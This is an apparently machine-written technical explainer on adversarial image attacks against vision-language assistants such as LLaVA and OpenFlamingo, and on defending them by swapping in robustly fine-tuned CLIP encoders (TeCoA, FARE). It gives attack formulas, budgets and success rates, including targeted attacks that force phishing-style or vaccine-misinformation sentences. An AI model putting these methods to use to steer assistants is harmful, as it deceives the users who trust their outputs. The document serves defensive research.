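# Replacing CLIP with an adversarially robust version in vision-language assistants

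## How does an assistant such as LLaVA take in an image, and how is it attacked?

A vision-language assistant combines a language model with a vision encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. Users can ask it to describe a picture or answer questions about it. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two openly published assistants from 2023, both use the image encoder from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP also has a text encoder, which these assistants don't use. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and a matching text would end up close together in a shared vector space.

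Small, deliberate changes to a picture's pixels can mislead this encoder, as they can most neural networks that process images. The picture looks the same to a person, but its vectors change a great deal, and the assistant describes something that is not there. Researchers have trained versions of CLIP that withstand such changes, and anyone can replace LLaVA's original encoder with one of them without changing the rest of the assistant. What this replacement can fix depends on where an image enters the assistant and how an attacker computes the changes.

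### From pixels to words

The CLIP encoder in both assistants is ViT-L/14. It cuts an image into square patches, and the 14 is the length of each side in pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder combines information across the patches over many layers and outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which these vectors form a 256 × 1,024 table. The encoder also produces the class token, a single vector that summarizes the whole image. CLIP uses the class token to match images with texts, whereas the assistants typically use the patch vectors. The word "embedding" can mean either the class token or the set of patch vectors.

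The language model in LLaVA-1.5 is Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. Vicuna represents every token of text (a word or a piece of one) as a vector. A projection layer, a small trained component between CLIP and Vicuna, converts each patch vector into the kind of vector Vicuna uses for tokens. Vicuna receives the converted vectors along with the user's question and produces the answer one token at a time. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes two stages of training. The first trains the projection layer on images with captions. The second trains the projection layer and the language model together on examples of instructions and good answers. CLIP is frozen in both stages, so its weights never change.

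OpenFlamingo connects the same encoder to a different language model, MPT-7B, through cross-attention layers added to the language model. In these layers, each text position supplies a query, and the image vectors supply keys and values. The position receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key. Image information therefore enters the language model at several depths, whereas in LLaVA it enters only at the input. Users can also give OpenFlamingo a few context images with captions as examples before the image they want described.

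For an attacker the two designs come to much the same thing. Both assistants assign a probability to a text $y$, given an image $x$ and a prompt $t$, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x, t) = \prod_{l} p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, t)$$

All the information the assistant gets about an image passes through CLIP. Neither the projection layer nor the cross-attention layers receive the pixels, so no later part of the assistant can check CLIP's output against the image. LLaVA's builders left CLIP frozen, so its encoder is the same one that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore prepare an image using only that encoder, without knowing which assistant will receive it or what the user will ask.

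Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *VEAttack* that a linear projection layer cannot completely remove the damage from an attack. If the attack moves the patch vectors by a distance of at least $\Delta$, the vectors that reach the language model move by at least $\sigma_{\min}\Delta$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the projection scales the length of any vector. The result requires $\sigma_{\min}$ to be above zero, and it does not show how much the answer changes, which has to be measured by experiment.

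### How an attacker computes the changes

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) considers an honest user who gives an assistant an image from the web, unaware that a third party has tampered with it. The tampering has to stay invisible, so the paper limits how far any pixel value can move. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Each pixel has three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Under a budget of 4/255, each value can change by at most 4, so a red value of 200 may end up anywhere between 196 and 204. The budget is written as a fraction of 255 because programs usually rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1.

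A change of 4/255 barely alters a single pixel, but the attacker can choose a separate change for each of the 150,528 color values in a 224 × 224 picture. Schlarmann and Hein used budgets of 1/255 and 4/255. Work on jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and doesn't need to hide the changes from anyone, often allows 16/255 or more.

An untargeted attack aims only to make the output wrong. The attacker takes a correct text $y$, such as a human caption, and looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the assistant least likely to produce it. In the usual terms, the attacker maximises the loss on the correct text, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability:

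$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x+\delta, t)$$

The condition under "max" is the budget: no single value in $\delta$ may exceed ε. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a text $\hat{y}$ that the assistant should produce, for instance a false news item or a link to a fraudulent website, and minimises the loss on it:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\sum_{l} \log p(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l}, x+\delta, t)$$

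Nobody can solve either problem exactly, so attackers approximate. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. All values then move by a fixed step $\alpha$ in their respective directions (in the opposite ones for a targeted attack), the program pulls back any value that has left the budget, and the procedure repeats. In the notation of Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, slightly shortened, one step is

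$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L)\right)$$

with $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ for the pulling back. PGD depends a good deal on the choice of $\alpha$. A later variant, APGD, sets its own step size as it goes and leaves the attacker to choose only the number of steps.

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. An attack that uses the weights is a white-box attack and is possible against any assistant whose weights are public. In a transfer attack, an attacker without the target's weights computes the adversarial image on a model whose weights they do have, then uses it on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistake.

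Two scores, CIDEr and VQA accuracy, recur in the results. CIDEr scores a caption by the word sequences it shares with human captions of the same image, giving more weight to sequences that are rare across the collection. Scores start at 0 and have no fixed upper limit; good systems exceed 100. When Schlarmann and Hein randomly shuffled 1,000 human captions among their images, the average score was 3.01. VQA accuracy is the share of questions about images that an assistant answers in agreement with human annotators.

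### What the attacks did to assistants without a defence

In 2023 Schlarmann and Hein attacked the strongest OpenFlamingo model then available, which had nine billion parameters. They ran 500 steps of APGD on each of 1,000 samples from COCO and Flickr30k for captioning, and OK-VQA and VizWiz for question answering. These are their results for untargeted attacks without context images.

| Test | Unperturbed | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
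|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 84.01 | 9.59 | 1.69 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 59.57 | 7.45 | 1.17 |
| OK-VQA (accuracy, %) | 34.72 | 1.92 | 1.14 |
| VizWiz (accuracy, %) | 17.94 | 3.05 | 2.06 |

At the larger attack budget, the model's COCO captions scored lower than randomly shuffled captions. At the smaller budget of 1/255, which changes each pixel value by at most one step, the model captioned a row of elephants as a kitten and a plate of Japanese food as Serena Williams and her husband. Adding four context images hardly helped, raising the COCO score at 1/255 from 9.59 to 11.30 when the attacker left those images unchanged.

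The targeted attacks are more worrying because a user may notice a nonsensical caption but has no reason to doubt a fluent one. Schlarmann and Hein counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the exact target sentence. With "Please reset your password" as the target, the attack succeeded on 51.66% of images at 1/255 and on all of them at 4/255. With a longer sentence about the side effects of vaccination, it succeeded on 4% at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255.

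They also measured how the results depend on the number of attack steps, using 100 COCO images at 1/255. The CIDEr score was 73.88 after one step of APGD, 38.57 after ten and 7.49 after 5,000. Targeted attacks had a success rate of 0% after ten steps, 12% after 100 and 83% after 5,000. This matters when reading later evaluations, because a short attack can make an undefended model look fairly robust.

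LLaVA's Vicuna and projection layer offered no more protection than OpenFlamingo's MPT and cross-attention. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with its original encoder. They used a sequence of APGD attacks that is stronger than the 2023 attack, and faster because it runs its slow steps only on images that earlier steps have not broken. At 2/255, LLaVA's COCO score fell from 115.5 to 4.0, and its accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs, fell from 74.5% to 2.9%. At 4/255, the accuracy was zero.

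All of these attacks used gradients through the entire assistant. VEAttack, by Mei and colleagues, uses only CLIP's image encoder, with no prompt, correct answer or language model. It alters each image to push its patch vectors as far as possible from their original direction. At 4/255, this cut LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 7.1. Attacking the class token, a vector LLaVA does not rely on, left the score at 25.5. Their follow-up, PA-Attack, pushes the patch vectors toward an unrelated region of the embedding space and concentrates on the patches the encoder weights most. It cut the score to 4.1.

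Attacking the encoder alone is therefore nearly as effective as attacking the whole assistant for captioning, but less effective for question answering. VEAttack reduced VQAv2 accuracy to 38.4%, while the attack on the whole assistant reduced it to zero. Mei and colleagues observed that LLaVA's output tokens put more attention on the words of the instruction when it answers a question than when it writes a caption. This probably means that an assistant with a useless picture can still guess many answers from the question, and that an attacker needs the language model's gradients to steer it away from the right guesses.

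The same experiments show that CLIP ViT-L/14 is a single point of weakness for the assistants that use it, but that a simple attack on it transfers unevenly to assistants with other encoders. Mei and colleagues computed attack images on CLIP ViT-L/14 and gave them to such assistants at the much larger budget of 16/255. MiniGPT-4's COCO score dropped from 96.7 to 55.2, but Qwen-VL lost only about 7 points out of 138.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 about as many out of 132.3.

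### Whether open assistants are still vulnerable

LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo are now old models, and some recent figures look reassuring at first. When Fox and colleagues attacked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 at 2/255 in 2025, its accuracy on VQAv2 questions fell only from 87.4% to 80.4%. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model from Meta, fell from 42.8% to 36.2%.

There are good reasons not to be reassured by these numbers. At 2/255 the attack took five steps of half a pixel level each, barely enough to reach the edge of the budget. The scoring accepted an answer if it matched any one annotator's, or if either answer contained the other. Llama's score on clean images was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues suspect their prompt format or image processing. The strongest reason is that LLaVA still kept 51.4% at a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker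 replace the picture with any other. An attack that does so little with unlimited freedom is weak, so its results at small budgets are no evidence of robustness.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four more recent open assistants, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision, using 50 gradient steps through the vision encoder only. A separate small language model judged whether the description of the altered image still matched that of the original. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the untargeted attack succeeded in 93.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the assistant. This budget is about three times the 4/255 used in the earlier work, and a strict judge would count some harmless rewording as a success. Even so, rates this high make it unlikely that newer encoders have solved the problem. Assistants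 also still share encoders. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen use the same one, which makes up 0.9% of the larger model's parameters.

Their targeted attacks succeeded much less often, from 2.0% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41.2% on Granite-Vision. Zini and colleagues take the low figure for Phi as a sign of robustness, which seems generous given that the untargeted attack succeeded against the same model 93% of the time. They paired source and target images at random, so an attack might have to make the model see a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. They also stopped after 50 steps, the point at which Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo were only beginning to work.

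A longer, more elaborate attack can achieve more, even without access to the target model's weights. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) computed targeted attacks on three freely available encoders, two of them smaller relatives of ViT-L/14 from the CLIP family, and used the resulting images against six open assistants, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The best existing method succeeded in 61.6% of cases after 300 steps. When a trained network supplied the starting point instead of random noise, the attack succeeded in 63.4% of cases after 50 steps. Transfer attacks like these usually need larger perturbation budgets than white-box attacks (Mei and colleagues ran an earlier example at 16/255), so these rates are not directly comparable with those for OpenFlamingo.

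## How is a robust encoder trained so that it can be swapped in without retraining?

LLaVA's projection layer and language model were trained on the vectors of one encoder, the original CLIP. A replacement encoder, however robust, will therefore work without retraining them only if it produces nearly the same vectors as the original CLIP for ordinary pictures. To withstand tampering, it must also produce nearly the same vectors for a tampered picture as for the untampered version.

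Researchers make robust encoders by adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on images altered to mislead it. For each batch of images, the program computes an attack on the current encoder, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage the attack does. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes doing this separately for every task as unscalable and resource-intensive. Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP once and use the result for captioning, question answering and classification. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the damage, which largely determines whether the new encoder works in an existing assistant without retraining.

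### TeCoA measures damage against class names

The earliest method for CLIP is TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, which Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It builds on CLIP's ability to classify images zero-shot, meaning without any training on the categories in question. For each of $K$ categories, the program writes a short text such as "A photo of a goldfish" and passes it through CLIP's text encoder $\psi$. The image $x$ goes through the image encoder $\phi$. Each category then gets a score, the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

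$$f_k(x) = \frac{\langle \phi(x), \psi(t_k)\rangle}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(t_k)\|}$$

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP's answer is the category with the highest score.

Training needs a loss, a number that is small when the answer is good. TeCoA uses the standard one for classifiers, cross-entropy. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct category $y$:

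$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

This loss falls as the image vector turns towards the text for its own category and away from the texts for the others. Adversarial fine-tuning then looks for the encoder weights that keep the loss low even for the worst change within the budget. With $z$ for the tampered version of training image $x_i$, the problem is

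$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i} \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y_i)$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, and ordinary gradient descent performs the outer minimisation. The images and labels come from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The 1,000 text vectors stay fixed throughout training.

Mao and colleagues kept the texts in adversarial training, whereas an ordinary image classifier has no texts, only one output per category. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for CLIP, explains that they did so because standard adversarial training breaks the correspondence between images and texts that CLIP learned in pretraining, and CLIP then loses its zero-shot ability. Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points over the original CLIP across ImageNet and 15 datasets not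 used in training.

This loss is poorly suited to an assistant, though, because it depends on an image only through the image's scores for 1,000 category names. It doesn't penalize a change to the encoder that keeps these scores in good order, even if the change ruins the comparison with every other text. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a TeCoA version of ViT-L/14 with a budget of 2/255 (TeCoA-2) and compared it with the original CLIP on unperturbed images. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.2% on ImageNet but fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on a dataset of car models. A caption also has to mention colours, actions and the positions of things, which no list of category names covers.

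Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, looked for the cause in the attacks generated during training. They attacked 10,000 ImageNet images and measured how far each image moved in CLIP's embedding space from its label and from a full caption written by another model. TeCoA's attack reduced the average cosine similarity with the label from 0.285 to 0.120, but the similarity with the caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. They conclude that TeCoA overfits to class labels and changes everything else in the picture minimally, though "minimally" is too strong when the similarity with the caption fell by about a third. Because the attack still affects the label more than the caption, training on it mainly trains the encoder to preserve an image's similarity with its label.

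### Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector

The other trouble with TeCoA for a swap has nothing to do with which texts it uses. Take the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8). They point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. But (3, 4) has length 5 and (6, 8) has length 10, and the distance between the two is

$$\sqrt{(6-3)^2 + (8-4)^2} = 5$$

If fine-tuning moved an image's vector from (3, 4) to (6, 8), all its category scores would stay the same, and so would the TeCoA loss. The encoder could therefore double the length of one image's vector and halve another's without changing the loss.

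Changes in vector length don't affect zero-shot classification, since it also uses cosine similarity. They do affect LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which use CLIP's vectors without normalizing them. Doubling a vector doubles a linear layer's output, apart from any constant the layer adds.

There is some evidence that these lengths matter in CLIP itself. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) studies the vectors before they are rescaled to length 1 and argues that rescaling loses important information. In a large set of captions, for example, the longest vectors belonged to unusual captions such as "I am not sure what this image is". For images, the distance from the average image vector had a mean of 7.59 and a variance of 0.19, so its standard deviation was only about 6% of the mean. These figures are for ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model than the ViT-L/14 in LLaVA, and for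 the single vector per image that CLIP compares with texts. If ViT-L/14 is similar, a language model trained with the original encoder was trained only on image vectors from a thin shell, and a new encoder whose vectors fall outside that shell gives it unfamiliar inputs.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that retraining the component between CLIP and the language model would repair the damage from changed lengths, but they see no easy repair for the dependence on ImageNet's category names. Because the swap is supposed to avoid retraining, they changed the loss instead.

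### FARE measures damage against the original encoder

Their method is called FARE, for "Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings". It drops the texts and labels and uses the original CLIP as the standard. With $\phi_0$ for the original encoder and $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the pixels, the loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi_0(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

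The loss for each image is the largest squared distance that an attacker within the budget can create between the new encoder's vector for the tampered image and the original encoder's vector for the clean one. Training minimises the sum of this loss over all training images.

A small loss means that the new encoder both stays close to the original on clean images and resists tampering. The maximum includes $\delta = 0$, where the attacker changes nothing, so the new encoder's vector for the clean image is at most $\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ from the original's. Its vector for any tampered version within the budget is also at most that far from the original's clean-image vector. By the triangle inequality, tampering can move the new encoder's output by at most $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would match the original on every training image, and no attack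 within the budget would change its output on those images.

The FARE loss also increases when an embedding's length changes. Moving an image's embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a FARE loss of $5^2 = 25$ but leaves the TeCoA loss unchanged.

Training starts with two identical copies of CLIP's image encoder, one frozen and one trainable. In each round, the program passes a batch of images through the frozen copy to get a target vector for each image. It then uses PGD to search for changes to the images, within the budget, that push the trainable copy's vectors as far as possible from their targets. Finally, it adjusts the trainable copy's weights to bring the vectors of these altered images back towards the targets. Because each adjustment changes the encoder, the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

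FARE's attack uses no text, but it damages the general content of an image more than TeCoA's does. Waseda and colleagues found that it lowered the image's similarity with the caption to 0.157, compared with 0.203 for TeCoA's attack, and the similarity between the attacked and clean images to 0.271, compared with 0.597. Only the similarity with the label stayed higher under FARE's attack, at 0.170 compared with 0.120. Waseda and colleagues, whose own method adds captions to the training, still count the missing text as a drawback because attackers in practice often use text to guide an attack.

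Training can also use the original CLIP as a looser target. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes FARE, which matches the original model's features, from methods that match its predictions over a set of classes. Matching predictions can help a classifier, but it looks less suitable for the swap. CLIP computes its predictions from cosine similarities, which don't depend on vector length, so the lengths of the vectors could again change.

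FARE is also fairly general because its target is the encoder it starts from. The developers of some newer assistants trained CLIP further together with the language model instead of keeping it frozen, so the original CLIP would be the wrong target. For these assistants, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE once the assistant is complete, with its own encoder as the target.

### What the theorem guarantees

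FARE never looks at a text, so one might worry that it damages CLIP's ability to match images with texts. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that it cannot do so as long as the vectors stay close to the original ones. Let $u = \phi_{\text{FT}}(x)$ be the fine-tuned encoder's vector for an image, $v = \phi_0(x)$ the original's, and $w = \psi(t)$ the vector of any text. Then

$$|\cos(u, w) - \cos(v, w)| \;\le\; \min\left(\frac{2}{\|u\|}, \frac{2}{\|v\|}\right)\|u - v\|$$

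The proof is short. A cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling each to length 1, so the difference on the left is the dot product of $w/\|w\|$ with $u/\|u\| - v/\|v\|$. Since $w/\|w\|$ has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\cos(u, w) - \cos(v, w)| \le \left\| \frac{u}{\|u\|} - \frac{v}{\|v\|} \right\|$$

and the text has dropped out of the problem. Now add and subtract $u/\|v\|$ inside the norm and split it in two:

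$$\left\| \frac{u}{\|u\|} - \frac{v}{\|v\|} \right\| \le \frac{\big|\,\|v\| - \|u\|\,\big|}{\|v\|} + \frac{\|u - v\|}{\|v\|}$$

The lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the first fraction is no larger than the second, and their sum is at most $2\|u-v\|/\|v\|$. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the same bound with $\|u\|$ in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds holds.

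Because the bound does not depend on the text, it holds for every text, including those that no training set contains. TeCoA has no comparable bound. The proof also does not require $u$ and $v$ to come from the same image, so $u$ can be the vector of a tampered image. The bound then limits how far an attack can shift the similarity between that image and any text.

The converse is false, because two vectors can be far apart and still give the same classification. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8), the bound allows cosine similarity to change by $\min(2/5, 2/10) \times 5 = 1$, but the actual change is 0 because they point in the same direction. TeCoA can therefore classify well and still be a poor replacement for the original CLIP encoder.

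The theorem covers zero-shot classification, where cosine similarity decides the answer. In a vision-language assistant, the vectors first go through a projection layer, which, if it is linear, stretches any difference between two vectors by at most a fixed factor. They then pass through dozens of language model layers, and the model picks one word at a time, each depending on the words before it. A small difference in the input may change nothing, or it may change an early word and with it the rest of the sentence, and no theorem about cosine similarity can determine which will happen.

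### The recipe and its cost

To make the encoders for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, or passes over the whole dataset. FARE doesn't use the labels, so it could train on any other set of images, but they chose ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. They trained on 224 × 224 pixel images in batches of 128, for about 20,000 weight updates in all. Each attack took ten PGD steps of 1/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose to a peak of $10^{-5}$ over the first 7% of training and then declined.

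Training each method at two perturbation budgets gives four encoders: TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 at 2/255, and TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 at 4/255. A larger budget makes the encoder more robust but reduces its performance on ordinary images.

The low learning rate is meant to preserve the original CLIP's abilities. In trials with the smaller ViT-B/32, raising the rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ made FARE about 5 points more robust on ImageNet, but lowered its average accuracy on unperturbed images from other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. FARE therefore uses the lower rate, despite the loss in robustness. Replacing the squared distance in the loss with the sum of absolute differences mattered much less, changing no average by more than half a point.

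Ten attack steps are more than usual. Two or three are enough when a model trains on ImageNet for 300 epochs, but Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning for only two epochs might need stronger attacks to compensate. Mao and colleagues trained TeCoA with two steps over ten epochs, at a budget of 1/255. Both schedules come to 20 attack steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues tuned their settings on FARE, but this did not put TeCoA at a disadvantage. When they trained a TeCoA ViT-B/32 with the new settings at the old budget, it beat the original TeCoA on ImageNet by 15.7 points on unperturbed images and by 17.4 points under attack at 1/255. On other datasets, it was better on unperturbed images and about equal under attack.

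In the same trial, FARE was less robust than TeCoA to attacks stronger than those used in training. Trained at 1/255, FARE kept 60.5% accuracy on unperturbed images from other datasets, against 53.1% for TeCoA and 64.1% for the original CLIP, and FARE and TeCoA were equally robust at 1/255. At 2/255, however, FARE scored 20.1% and TeCoA 26.6%, and at 4/255 the scores were 2.9% and 9.6%. Schlarmann and colleagues call this "slightly lower robustness", which is fair at 2/255 but understates the difference at 4/255.

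They put the cost of fine-tuning at about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP in the first place. The number of images alone would suggest even less. OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 epochs on 400 million images, which makes 12.8 billion image passes. Two epochs of ImageNet are 2.56 million, or 0.02% of that. But each image in adversarial fine-tuning goes through the encoder and back once for every attack step and once more for the weight update:

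$$\frac{2 \times 1.28\ \text{million} \times 11}{32 \times 400\ \text{million}} \approx 0.0022$$

This is 0.22%, so the claim holds. This rough count leaves out the pass through the frozen copy during fine-tuning and the text encoder's computation during CLIP's original training. Including them would not change the order of magnitude.

LLaVA-1.5 normally takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, according to *Double Visual Defense* (2025). Images of that size have 576 patches, but FARE's fine-tuning used images with 256, and its loss does not account for the difference.

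### How far the vectors move

Schlarmann and colleagues checked how training had changed the embeddings on 500 ImageNet validation images, which are separate from the training images. For each encoder, they measured the squared distance between its embedding of an image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. They did this once with the image unperturbed and once with it perturbed by 100 steps of APGD at 4/255 to maximize the distance.

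| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

The original CLIP is at distance zero from itself on clean images, and an attack throws it very far off. TeCoA-4 is already at 292.7 before anyone has tampered with the image, while FARE-4 reaches only 81.9 under attack. These are squared distances, so TeCoA-4 is about 1.9 times as far from the original (17.1 against 9.0). The attack then adds only 42.3 to TeCoA-4's figure, not much more than the 34.3 it adds to FARE-4's. This suggests that TeCoA-4 is quite steady, only in the wrong place: it has settled on vectors of its own, and LLaVA's projection layer knows nothing about them. (This increase is not quite the same thing as the movement that the attack causes, since a vector can move sideways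 without getting much further from the original.)

FARE-2 stays closer to the original encoder than FARE-4 on clean images but moves further from it under attack, as expected given that it was trained against smaller perturbations. Neither matches the original exactly, so the language model receives somewhat different input after the swap, which causes the loss of performance on clean images.

The comparison favours FARE by design, because the attack targets the distance that FARE's training minimises and TeCoA's does not. It shows that FARE's training works on new photographs of the same kind, but it might work less well on screenshots or scanned documents. 100 steps of APGD find a large distance, though not necessarily the largest.

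These figures suggest that the theorem's bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice. A squared distance of 47.6 is a distance of about 6.9. To guarantee that no cosine similarity changes by more than 0.1, the bound would need vectors of length $2 \times 6.9 / 0.1 = 138$ or more. Even a change of 0.1 is large, since the similarity between an image and its own label averages only 0.285. The statistics that Levi and Gilboa give for ViT-B/32 imply a typical length of about 10. ViT-L/14 may well produce longer vectors, but they are unlikely to be more than ten times as long. The theorem therefore explains why training should keep the vectors close, but tests are needed to show whether FARE-4 has brought them close enough.

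### LLaVA uses vectors that the training did not target

FARE's loss measures distances only for the class token, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the encoder's second-last layer, and OpenFlamingo uses the vectors of all tokens. In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues included all tokens in the loss. This took more memory and computing time and brought no improvement, so they kept to the class token.

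This plausibly works because the class token in the encoder's last layer collects information from the second-last layer's patch vectors, which are the ones LLaVA takes. Large errors in these vectors would normally change the class token too, so training the class token to stay stable also limits those errors to some extent. The constraint is indirect, however, because the class token is a weighted mixture of what the patches contribute. Errors in patches with little weight, or errors that cancel each other, barely change it. The last layer's own patch vectors don't enter the loss at all.

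The class token and the patch vectors don't always change together. When Mei and colleagues attacked the original encoder, LLaVA's captions suffered much more when the attack targeted the patch vectors than when it targeted the class token. An attacker could also target a FARE encoder's patch vectors, which its training never directly constrained.

The loss and the theorem don't establish how robust LLaVA is with FARE inside it. Only attacks on the complete assistant can measure that, because their gradients run through the patch vectors. Under such attacks at 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured a COCO score of 40.9 with FARE-4, compared with 3.1 with the original encoder.

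## How well do captions and answers hold up under attack after the swap?

The COCO score of 40.9 for LLaVA with FARE-4 comes from an evaluation of two complete assistants, OpenFlamingo 9B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. Schlarmann and colleagues put each of their four robust encoders into both assistants, left the language models and connecting layers unchanged, and ran untargeted white-box attacks. The attacker knows about the swap and computes gradients through the robust encoder, which makes the test much harder than if the attacker thought the assistant still used the original CLIP.

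The assistants wrote captions for images from COCO and Flickr30k and answered questions from VQAv2 and TextVQA. The TextVQA questions are about writing in the picture, such as a shop sign, so the encoder has to preserve fine detail. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 500 random images from each dataset at 2/255 and 4/255, and measured clean performance on all available images. They ran only the clean tests on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA because the attacks take a lot of computing time.

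### What the swap saves

These are the scores of LLaVA under attack, in CIDEr for the two caption datasets and in percent for the two sets of questions.

| Encoder | COCO 2/255 | COCO 4/255 | Flickr30k 2/255 | Flickr30k 4/255 | TextVQA 2/255 | TextVQA 4/255 | VQAv2 2/255 | VQAv2 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 23.2 | 15.3 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
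| FARE-2 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 27.9 | 19.5 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE-4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 31.4 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 10.9 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

With the original CLIP, captioning and question-answering scores fall almost to zero under attack at 4/255, while all four robust encoders score far higher. Even with FARE-4, though, the same attack cuts LLaVA's scores by more than half. Its COCO caption score falls 60% from 102.4 on unperturbed images, and its scores fall 63% on Flickr30k, 61% on TextVQA and 55% on VQAv2.

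A CIDEr score of 40.9 is an average, and it could come from 500 mediocre captions or from a mixture of good and useless ones. Some are certainly useless. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, show a photograph for which LLaVA with FARE-4 wrote about a person on a bench at sunset before the attack and about a black cat on a table after it. (The first caption was probably wrong too, since another version of LLaVA saw a woman on a surfboard.)

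LLaVA with FARE-4 scores 30.5% on VQAv2 under attack at 4/255, which is lower than the 38.4% it scored with the original CLIP when Mei and colleagues attacked only the encoder. An assistant that guessed from the question alone would therefore probably do better than LLaVA with FARE-4 does on these attacked images. An attack on the whole assistant can steer it away from correct guesses, and FARE-4 makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

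These results show that an attacker who will accept any wrong caption still has a good chance of succeeding at 4/255 after the swap. This limits the claim in Schlarmann and colleagues' abstract that stealthy attacks on users "are no longer possible". They base that claim on tests in which the attacker tries to make LLaVA produce a particular sentence.

### Where TeCoA keeps up with FARE

FARE-4 beats TeCoA-4 on captions and on TextVQA at both attack strengths, 2/255 and 4/255. On VQAv2, TeCoA-4 leads by 0.3 points at 2/255 and by 1.2 points at 4/255. With 500 questions, 1.2 points equals six correct answers, so it is fairest to call VQAv2 a tie.

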